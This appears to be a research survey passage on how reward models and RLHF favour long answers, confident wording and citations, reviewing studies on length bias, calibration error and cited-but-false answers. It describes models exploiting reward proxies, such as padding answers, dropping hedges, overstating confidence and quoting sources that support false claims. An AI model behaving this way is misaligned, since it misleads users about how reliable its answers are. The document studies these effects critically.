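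An invented example with three answers shows how the same reward can both improve a model's answers and make them worse. The starting model gives a careless answer (reward 0) 59% of the time, a good answer (reward 1) 40% of the time, and a long, impressive answer with a hidden error (reward 1.3) 1% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rewards mean that 73% of raters prefer the good answer to the careless one, and 57% prefer the impressive answer to the good one. The table applies the exponential formula as the KL penalty gets weaker.

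| $\beta$ | Careless | Good | Long with hidden error | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59% | 40% | 1% | 0.41 |
| 1 | 34% | 63% | 2% | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 1% | 89% | 10% | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 67% | 33% | 1.10 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 9% | 91% | 1.27 |

Careless answers disappear first, because raters clearly reject them, and both good and impressive answers take their place. After that, the reward can rise only if impressive answers replace good ones. The average reward rises with each row, so a developer who watched only that number would choose the last row. A developer who stopped at $\beta = 0.2$ could truthfully report that training had more than doubled the share of good answers, even though the share with a hidden error had grown tenfold.

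The reward model in this example always predicts the raters' preferences correctly, but real reward models add errors of their own. Shapira and colleagues point out that under strong optimisation, a few answers with extreme rewards can dominate the outcome. A feature can then spread even if answers with it get lower rewards on average, as long as the highest-scoring answers happen to have it.

### The evidence from 2023

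Singhal and colleagues measured how much of RLHF's apparent success came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's comparisons of long answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions from the Stack Exchange websites, ranked by upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers and was instructed to make one worse. Only WebGPT therefore reflects the judgments of raters in the usual sense.

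The average answer grew longer on all three datasets, from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The researchers then sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so about 2% of the gain was independent of length. That share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers had little room to grow because they were already close to the length limit.

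The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers had similar lengths before and after training, which leaves little to compare within each band. When the researchers tripled the KL penalty, the average answer stayed at 120 tokens, but the share of the gain independent of length rose to 15%. The rest of the gain is not all padding either. If an answer earned more reward because it had room for a useful explanation, this method attributes the gain to length.

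A more direct test replaced the learned reward with one based only on length. This reward peaked at a set target (156 tokens for WebGPT). On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The figures were 64% and 63% on RLCD, and 59% and 58% on Stack. Each test used 500 prompts, too few to distinguish results this close.

The win rates came from OpenAI's models, given a set of prompts to simulate human judges. Singhal and colleagues warn that these simulated judges may themselves favour length, but length alone didn't determine their choices. The WebGPT model trained only on length averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as the model trained with ordinary RLHF, and did nearly as well. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the average was 141 tokens and the win rate was 48%.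 Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so that training on length had to produce more descriptive text. Judged by win rate, the learned reward thus added little to what simply training for somewhat longer answers could achieve, though nobody checked whether any of the answers were more accurate.

Much of the increase in the preference for length happened in the reward model, before any reinforcement learning. In the WebGPT data, the longer answer was preferred 55.7% of the time. A reward model trained on that data gave scores that had an average correlation of 0.72 with length across eight answers to the same prompt. Yet it picked the preferred answer only 61.5% of the time, a modest improvement on always picking the longer one.

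Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs of answers through training to see how this came about. For most pairs, the reward model never learned to give the two answers very different scores. In most of the pairs it did separate clearly, the preferred answer was also the longer one. When the model strongly favored the wrong answer, that answer was nearly always the longer one. The easily separated pairs apparently had an outsized effect on what the model learned.

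The team tried to limit length at several stages, including with a length penalty. Changes to the reinforcement learning step reduced the growth but did not eliminate it in every case. Rescaling the rewards on WebGPT cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128. The shorter answers still won 49% of simulated comparisons with those from ordinary RLHF, so the extra length apparently did not make answers more appealing to the simulated judges.

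Changing the preference data had more varied effects. The researchers discarded pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On Stack, the policy trained with the resulting reward model wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting model, and beat ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was right only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, which suggests it had learned little besides length (though it also had less data to learn from). On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length hardly changed, falling from 0.67 to 0.62. So preference training doesn't have to make answers longer, but a remedy that worked on one dataset could fail on another.

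### Comparing reward models with people

Singhal and colleagues compared answers that differed in many ways besides length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to change one feature at a time. The model rewrote an answer to exaggerate its length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. It then rewrote the result to remove that feature, so that both versions were the model's rewrites. The team scored the pairs with four reward models and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature.

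On average, the reward models preferred a different answer from the majority of people on 39.4% of the pairs, where chance would give 50%. For jargon and vagueness, the disagreement was above 50%. It was lowest for lists, at 12.6%, because people liked lists too. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models, so features that raised an answer's score tended to make people slightly less likely to choose it.

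Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause in the human preference data used to train the reward models. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers used jargon, raters preferred that answer 54.4% of the time. When only one used a list, they preferred it 65.5% of the time. Jargon may accompany expertise in ordinary data, and raters may have been rewarding the expertise. A reward model that rewards the jargon itself will also reward a rewrite that adds only jargon, which produces the gap between human and proxy reward.

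The rewrites didn't keep the content exactly the same. In the paper's illustration of length, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a wordy one that also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. A higher score for the second version could partly reflect the added information. Participants could also call a tie, but the disagreement formula counts only whether a majority chose the exaggerated version, so a tie would count as a vote for the plain one. The majority's choice also doesn't establish which answer was more accurate.

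To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated feature and the chosen answer didn't. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models were essentially unchanged. Nearly all the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. Disagreement about length fell by only 3.4 points. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The original reward models had favoured the exaggerated version of those two features no more often than people did, so the added penalty moved them away from human judgment.

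### Reward models that penalise length

By 2026, the direction of length bias depended on the reward model and how it was tested. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined four recent reward models and one from 2023 based on a model called DeBERTa. They used school arithmetic problems, whose answers are easy to check. For each problem, they paired a wrong solution with a correct one of similar length, about 170 to 180 words. They then had a language model pad the correct solution to an average of 477 words and repeated the comparison. If length didn't matter, a reward model would identify the correct solution equally often in both tests.

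The first two columns of figures below show the share of problems on which the correct solution scored higher. The last two show the correlation between reward and length, first across answers to many prompts and then among 64 answers to the same prompt.

| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer verbose | Correlation, mixed prompts | Correlation, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
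| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 | −0.06 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 | 0.09 |

DeBERTa showed the classic bias toward length: it couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it usually picked the correct one when that one was padded. The four newer reward models did worse when the correct solution was verbose. The AllenAI model's accuracy fell by 25 percentage points, to not much better than chance. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the developers of these models had curated their training data to remove the preference for length.

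The correlations across mixed prompts seem to contradict this, since all five reward models gave higher scores to longer answers. But some prompts call for longer answers, and answers to different prompts never compete with each other in training. The policy's choice depends on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, so the last column, which gives the same-prompt correlations, is the most relevant to the derivation above. Those correlations are small, and one is negative. Singhal and colleagues found much higher same-prompt correlations, 0.55 to 0.72, in their 2023 reward models, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and answers.

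A small correlation with length can have a large effect if the KL penalty is weak relative to the rewards. Reward models use very different scales. On a standard test set, the average gap between good and bad answers was 10.7 points for Skywork Qwen 8B and 2.8 for the AllenAI model. With the same KL coefficient $\beta$, typical score differences from the Skywork model would influence a policy almost four times as strongly.

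The arithmetic test also compared verbose correct solutions only with wrong ones of ordinary length. It never compared a verbose wrong solution with a concise correct one, which is the most worrying combination. A reward model that penalises verbosity should do well on that comparison, and DeBERTa would probably do badly. A 477-word solution to a school problem arguably deserves a lower score than a short one, since most people would rather read the short one, but not a score so low that a wrong answer wins. Any mistakes introduced by the padding would also justify a lower score.

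Fein and colleagues largely removed the effect without retraining. They found the direction in each reward model's internal activations that separated verbose solutions from concise ones, and subtracted it before the model computed its score. The AllenAI model's accuracy on verbose correct solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, but DeBERTa's fell from 83.7% to 46.6% because it could not do the task without the length cue.

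When each reward model instead picked the best of 64 unpadded solutions from a small language model, the correction changed the accuracy of the four newer models by at most 0.2 percentage points, so length evidently determined few of their choices. But arithmetic answers can be checked, and Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure in open-ended writing.

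### Length in deployed assistants

The products people use may still give long answers even though some public reward models have a weaker length bias. For *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) gave 76 assistants 304 prompts that need only a few words or a single line of code, and counted the characters beyond a minimal sufficient answer. When asked to name the largest planet in the solar system, which takes one word, several assistants added accurate but unnecessary details: Jupiter's diameter in two units, its mass relative to the other planets and a bulleted list of facts.

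GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, was the most concise assistant overall, with a typical excess of 23 characters. GPT-5.2 ranked ninth, averaging 87. Among the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones tended to be wordier, but the correlation was only 0.21, which could easily arise by chance in a sample of that size. Borisov and colleagues suggest that preference training contributes to the excess. Their comparison can't test this, because the assistants also differ in size, data and every other stage of training. Recent models can be brief on at least some kinds of question. GPT-5's answers to the factual questions exceeded the minimum by a median of 8.5 characters.

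## Confident wording

The short answer about lead pipes contains the words "probably" and "I don't think". The long one expresses no doubt, even in its false claim about boiling. It is harder to establish whether RLHF teaches models to sound sure than whether it makes them wordy, because words are easy to count and "confidence" can refer to several different properties of an answer.

### Internal probabilities, stated confidence and tone

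A language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next. On a multiple-choice question, its probability for "B" measures how strongly it favours that answer, but the user never sees this number. Verbalized confidence is the certainty the model states in its answer, in words or as a number, such as "Confidence: 8". Tone is how firmly the rest of the answer makes its claims. "It's Nouakchott", "I'm certain it's Nouakchott" and "I think it's Nouakchott" all name the capital of Mauritania, but they differ in how firmly they commit to it.

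A model can assign accurate probabilities to its answers and still word them too confidently. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a model that assigns 70% confidence to each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 of them right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but if every answer reads "The answer is X", users can't tell that three in ten are wrong.

According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), models' internal activations contain well-calibrated information about whether an answer is right, but the direction in those activations that controls stated confidence is almost unrelated to that information. In some tests in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points and the model's token probabilities by 25 to 60 points.

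A language model's internal probabilities are often calibrated before reinforcement learning, meaning that answers with a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) explains that text prediction rewards a model for matching how often each continuation occurs in its training data. Reinforcement learning rewards it for producing whatever scores best, so even a slight advantage in score can push an answer's probability towards 100%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's plots showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

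### How to calculate calibration error

The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets five right:

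| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 4 | 67% | 0.6 × 0.23 = 0.14 |
| 60% | 4 | 1 | 25% | 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14 |

The ECE is 0.28. If the model had stated 50% for every answer, the ECE would be zero, but users could no longer tell which answers were more likely to be right. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and which Steyvers and colleagues applied to human readers. With ties counting as half, the AUROC is 0.70 here and would be 0.5 if every answer had the same confidence.

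ECE can also fall while a model's stated confidence rises. Suppose further training raises the number of right answers to eight, and the model now gives 95% confidence for every answer. Average stated confidence has risen from 78% to 95%, but the ECE has dropped to 0.15 because accuracy rose even more. The AUROC has fallen to 0.5, so users can no longer use the stated confidence to judge which answers to trust.

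### How reward models and raters treat hedging

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested how an open-source reward model scores confident and uncertain wording. They call phrases such as "I'm certain" strengtheners and phrases such as "I think" weakeners; plain statements have neither. They gave the model questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". No reply named a city, so the score could depend only on the wording. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86.

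Raters' preference for plain answers over hedged ones was much weaker than the reward model's gap of 5.89 points between plain and hedged openings implies. Taken at face value, that gap means raters would prefer the plain opening 99.7% of the time. Zhou and colleagues looked for weakeners and strengtheners in four preference datasets used to train the reward model. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). In direct comparisons, hedged answers won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. So raters penalised hedging but didn't favour expressions of certainty.

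Even if plain answers beat hedged ones by 55% to 45%, the best-fitting difference in reward would be only 0.2 points. The reward model was presumably trained on few replies that stop before giving an answer, so its scores for them may be very inaccurate. The experiment is better evidence that the reward model penalises hedges than of how much a hedge would lower the score of a complete answer.

Raters may also have had a good reason to mark hedged answers down. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine chat models to signal their certainty on multiple-choice questions, confidently worded answers were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, compared with 25% for random guessing. A rater who cared only about accuracy would therefore also choose hedged answers less often. To separate a preference for accuracy from a dislike of hedging, raters would have to compare the same complete answer with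 and without the hedge, which this study didn't ask them to do.

The original GPT-3 and its supervised fine-tuned version used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the RLHF version used more strengtheners. Llama 2 showed the same reversal, but its chat version had gone through both kinds of training. A penalty on hedging is enough to explain this without any preference for strengtheners, because the prompts asked the models to express a degree of certainty and the reward model scored strengtheners 2.7 points above weakeners. Without such a request, the models rarely used either.

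Users treat plain statements as confident ones. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of replies to hard trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on about 90% of plain statements, the same share as for statements with strengtheners (expressions of certainty), and chose to look up about 90% of hedged ones. A model that merely stops hedging will therefore seem certain. It may also seem more accurate, since crowdworkers in a study by Hosking and colleagues missed more errors in assertive text.

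A few confident mistakes had lasting effects. In a 50-round game, other participants saw complete answers and learned after each decision whether the answer was right. One group saw five wrong answers with strengtheners in the first 20 rounds, and reliable wording after that. They made the right decision in 86% of the later rounds. Another group instead saw five correct answers with needless hedges early on, and made the right decision in 98% of the later rounds.

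### Identical answers with different confidence scores

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test of how stated confidence affects reward models' preferences. They used RewardBench, a test set that pairs a better ("chosen") answer with a worse ("rejected") one. They added a random confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), and an instruction explaining the scale. When two copies of an answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the high-confidence copy, even for rejected answers. When the better answer had the low score and the worse one had the high score, the models chose the worse answer much more often than without scores.

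Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally contain no such scores, so raters can't have taught the reward models this preference directly. The models must have generalised it from something else, perhaps the association between hedging and rejection that Zhou and colleagues found.

The researchers also compared two pairs of public models before and after preference training. One pair used PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF), and the other used DPO. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the models without preference training stated a range of confidence levels, while the preference-trained models mostly stated levels near the top of the scale.

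### Two corrections to the reward

Leng and colleagues' first correction, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. Each training example contains a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, both with a high score $h$ and with a low score $l$. Training lowers

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c,h)-r(x,y_c,l)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_r,l)-r(x,y_r,h)\big)$$

The first term trains the reward model to score high confidence above low confidence on chosen answers, and the second trains it to do the reverse on rejected ones.

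The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation during reinforcement learning. It removes the confidence score from the answer, obtains the reward $\hat r$ for the rest, and then computes

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \Delta)\,(s - 0.5)$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, $w$ is 2, and $\Delta$ is a running average of recent rewards. Suppose an answer scores one point above average. Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to its reward, and stating 10% subtracts 0.8. For an answer one point below average, the signs are reversed.

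The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA when it answered without writing out its reasoning. The last column is accuracy plus ECE, which equals the model's average stated confidence if it overstates its confidence at every level.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.59 | 93% |
| PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.58 | 94% |
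| PPO with confidence prompts | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.51 | 100% |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.56 | 89% |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.58 | 82% |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, raising expected calibration error (ECE) above that of the starting model. But in their results for Llama 3 8B, ECE fell in 9 of 12 tests. For Mistral 7B, it rose slightly in most tests. Llama could still have become more confident while its ECE fell. On CommonsenseQA, its average stated confidence apparently rose by about one percentage point while its accuracy rose by almost five, so the gap between them narrowed.

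The third row is better evidence that the reward model causes overconfidence. In ordinary PPO, the training prompts never included requests for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias toward high scores could not affect training. When the researchers added such requests to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the uncorrected reward model, stated confidence rose to nearly 100% and was no longer useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

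Both corrections reduced ECE without much loss of accuracy. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, Llama 3 8B scored 8.00 after PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. But neither correction raised the AUROC on CommonsenseQA, so the models stated lower confidence overall without getting better at identifying their mistakes. Some failures hardly changed. On school arithmetic without written reasoning, Llama 3 8B after PPO-C was right about 10% of the time and still had an ECE of 0.80.

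Leng and colleagues also applied the PPO-M idea to DPO. For Mistral 7B on TruthfulQA, ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.10. Ordinary DPO on the same additional data lowered it to 0.21, so part of the improvement came from the extra training.

The corrections are easy to apply because they need no correctness labels, but they use preference as a substitute for accuracy. If raters chose the long answer about lead pipes, PPO-M would train the reward model to favor high confidence for that answer. PPO-C would also favor high confidence if the reward model scored the answer above average.

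PPO-C also gives the policy no reason to state an intermediate confidence. Its bonus is proportional to $s - 0.5$, so if an answer is more likely to score one point above average than one point below, stating 100% earns the highest expected reward. By contrast, a penalty equal to the squared difference between $s$ and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) is lowest on average when $s$ matches the true probability. Rewards for accurate confidence can still fail if the model never tries other confidence levels. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning relies on confidence values the current policy produces, and proposes supervised fine-tuning to reshape them first.

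### Newer models

Models newer than those in these experiments also give users few signs of doubt. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They also asked each question with a key detail missing, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" without the chief's name. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the incomplete questions and answered the rest.

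Across both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, but only 2.1% used emphatic words like "definitely". The other 73.2% were mostly plain statements. Hedges appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, but they predicted errors only weakly (AUROC 0.56). The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging, and the study didn't compare models before and after RLHF.

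Stated confidence has similar problems. On the narrow task in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), five of six frontier models gave confidence levels that had no useful relation to whether they were right. Average confidence differed reliably from model to model, so a stated level was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right.

Training on correctness alone can also produce overconfidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) derives this result for reinforcement learning that rewards only whether a complete response is right. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B in three ways on the same seven benchmarks and measured its internal confidence. Supervised fine-tuning cut the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.163 to 0.034. DPO made confidence less reliable, as did GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in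 training on checkable tasks. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), GRPO improved accuracy but left confidence almost unchanged, clustered near 100%.

RLHF does not always raise confidence. In one 2026 experiment, ordinary RLHF left it unchanged, while a length penalty raised it. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated stated confidence to a small set of internal components, but it studies only models that have finished training. As a next step, it suggests comparing the same model after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF.

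### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, offer an explanation based on how models are tested rather than on raters. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with any chance of being right gains by guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

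They propose telling the model that a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If its chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The average score from answering is positive only when $p > t$. With $t = 0.75$, a mistake subtracts three points. A model that is 80% sure therefore gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% sure loses 0.2.

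The later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tests how scoring affects a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. On 4,326 factual questions, the safeguard reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but raised its average score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each mistake carried a one-point penalty. These figures imply that wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%, yet a developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the safeguard had made the model worse. When the prompt announced penalties of three or nine points, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had never answered.

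These results show that accuracy scores reward guessing and that the models guess too much, but they don't show that the scores caused the excessive guessing. OpenAI says in *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They influence models indirectly, because developers select data, methods and models to get high scores. The same scores also imply that, under ordinary instructions, Gemini 3 Pro abstained on about 1% of questions and Claude Opus 4.5 on about 33%. Their developers face the same public tests, so something else must also affect how often a model abstains.

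The test-scoring explanation also covers only part of what Zhou and colleagues observed. The formal result of Kalai and colleagues is about whether to answer, not how to word the answer. A grader that checks only the final answer gives "I think it's Nouakchott" the same point as "It's Nouakchott", so accuracy scoring creates no incentive to drop the hedge, but ratings from people who dislike hedging do.

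An experiment could use this difference to separate the two causes. Researchers would train copies of one model on the same prompts, some with raters' preferences and others with automatic grades for correctness. If raters are responsible, the first group should stop hedging even where its answers stay the same. Balancing the preference data so that hedged answers win as often as equally accurate unhedged ones should prevent this. If scoring is responsible, the second group should stop saying "I don't know", and giving credit for abstaining should reverse that.

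Studies suggest that either cause can be enough. Leng and colleagues drove stated confidence to nearly 100% with a learned reward and no test scores, and Xie and colleagues degraded internal confidence without raters. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) adds a third possibility, that models are too confident specifically when they assess their own answers.

### The claims in "The Polite Liar"

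DeVilling makes the broadest case against RLHF, arguing that raters reward fluent, assured answers and penalise "I don't know", so training produces systems that are indifferent to truth. The essay compares their output to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech meant to make an impression whether or not it is true. DeVilling describes the essay as conceptual and presents no new data, so the case depends on the studies it cites.

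Research by Stiennon and colleagues on summarising text has been cited for the claim that raters prefer assertive answers to hedged ones. Ratings of summaries are indirect evidence of how raters judge answers to questions when the model may not know the answer. Zhou and colleagues' pooled data, which included OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, support the claim that raters mark down hedges, but not the claim that they reward strong assertions.

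DeVilling also cites a study by Ayers and colleagues in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's replies to patients over physicians' replies, and concludes that the evaluators rewarded style over factual grounding. But according to a passage DeVilling quotes from the study, nobody independently evaluated the replies' accuracy, so the preferred replies may have been more accurate, less accurate or no different.

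RLHF can favor accuracy, so the claim that "truth carries no gradient" is too strong. Hosking and colleagues' raters marked answers down slightly for factual errors, and in Leng and colleagues' experiments, ordinary PPO with a learned reward raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy in 10 of 12 tests.

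## Citations as a sign of reliability

The long answer about lead pipes cites a public-health page for its false claim about boiling. A rater who opened that page would find that it covers only germs. Unlike length or confident wording, a citation gives readers a source to check. But citations also make an answer look well researched to people who never follow the links.

### Why developers added references

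OpenAI's WebGPT (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) was an early attempt to make answers easier to check. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 to search the web through a text-only browser, copy out passages and write an answer that cites them. Nearly all the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Researching every claim themselves would have been difficult and subjective for raters, so the team asked them to judge whether each claim had support, either from a reliable reference or from common knowledge.

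The team collected about 21,500 comparisons, each taking around ten minutes. In the full procedure, raters judged how trustworthy the sources were and marked the support for every claim before choosing an answer. For most of the project, though, the researchers required all of these steps in only one comparison in ten. In the rest, raters only had to give a final verdict, which was all that training used.

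Nakano and colleagues expected references to make raters agree more. Their raters agreed 73% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's, though the tasks differed. Singhal and colleagues found that raters in this dataset still chose the longer answer slightly more often, so references and extra time didn't remove the preference for length.

The best version of WebGPT generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. In one test, the researchers removed all citations from these answers and asked new raters to compare them with the most popular Reddit answers. The raters preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time, so people liked their substance, or at least their style, even without citations. WebGPT also beat GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, where 75% of its answers were true.

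Nakano and colleagues warned that their method encourages a model to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if those references don't represent the evidence fairly. They also expected users to rely too much on the answers, partly because citations made them look authoritative.

### Supported but false

DeepMind's GopherCite made checking easier still by quoting the evidence. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained a 280-billion-parameter model to follow each answer with a quotation from a web page, and software ensured that the quotation was exact. Before choosing between answers, raters judged whether each was "plausible", meaning a reasonable reply in conversation, and "supported", meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true.

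On 115 factual questions, reinforcement learning from human preferences raised the share of first attempts that were both plausible and supported from 50% to 61%. Generating 64 answers without reinforcement learning and keeping the one with the highest reward gave a plausible and supported answer to 80% of the questions.

On TruthfulQA, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. The original Gopher model, which gave no evidence, was truthful and informative 21.2% of the time. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The quotation was genuine and on topic, and raters marked the answer as supported.

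Strictly, the raters should have rejected the answer, because their instructions told them to reject any answer they knew to be false. Their comments suggest that they saw the problem. Menick and colleagues point to a deeper difficulty with requiring quotes. If no web page denies that Red Bull makes people grow wings, the model has no passage to quote in support of the true answer. It did better when asked how much of the brain people use, because many articles debunk the myth that they use only 10%.

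Citations can also fail on ordinary questions. An accurate quotation can come from a page that is wrong, or from a study that later experiments failed to reproduce. GopherCite's raters and reward model were shown only the passage that the policy had chosen, so neither could penalise the policy for leaving out contrary evidence. If the long answer about lead pipes had quoted a blog that recommends boiling water to remove lead, its claim would have been supported but still false.

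### Citation accuracy in early search assistants

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) tested four commercial search engines that wrote cited answers, using 1,450 queries for each. Their 34 annotators rated how helpful and informative an answer seemed before comparing its claims with the cited pages. Citation recall, the share of statements that their citations fully support, averaged 51.5%. Citation precision, roughly the share of citations that support the statement they accompany, averaged 74.5%.

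| System | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between usefulness and citation precision, and conclude that answers that seem more helpful often have inaccurate citations. The correlation doesn't support a claim that strong. It matches the one between the average scores of the four systems in the table, so it rests on four data points, and the usefulness scores differ by less than a third of a point. Within any one system, the more useful answers could still have had better citations.

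The correlation also doesn't imply that bad citations fooled anyone. The researchers attribute it to some systems copying from their sources. Copied text matches its source, which raises precision, but it may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat reproduced statements about biological evolution, with accurate citations. YouChat, which people rated most useful, often gave no citation at all, so citations did not win approval in this comparison.

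### What users of Search Arena preferred

A larger study, *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), looked at individual choices on a public website where people put their own questions to two anonymous assistants with web search and could vote for the better answer. In seven weeks in the spring of 2025, the site collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from 11,650 users in 136 countries. Only about a fifth of the prompts asked for a simple fact.

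To estimate what went with a winning vote, they added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\alpha_A - \alpha_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$ are the general strengths of the two assistants, $z_k$ is the normalised difference between their answers on feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight of that feature. The weight for the number of citations was 0.209. If the assistants were equally strong, an answer with a normalised lead of one unit in citations would win $\sigma(0.209)$, or about 55%, of votes. The weight for length was 0.334, so the same lead in length would win about 58%.

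The researchers then tested whether the quality of the citations mattered. They took about 100 conversations for each of eight kinds of request and downloaded the cited pages. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, split the answers into claims and labelled each cited page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. The number of supporting citations had a weight of 0.29, and the number of irrelevant citations had a weight of 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

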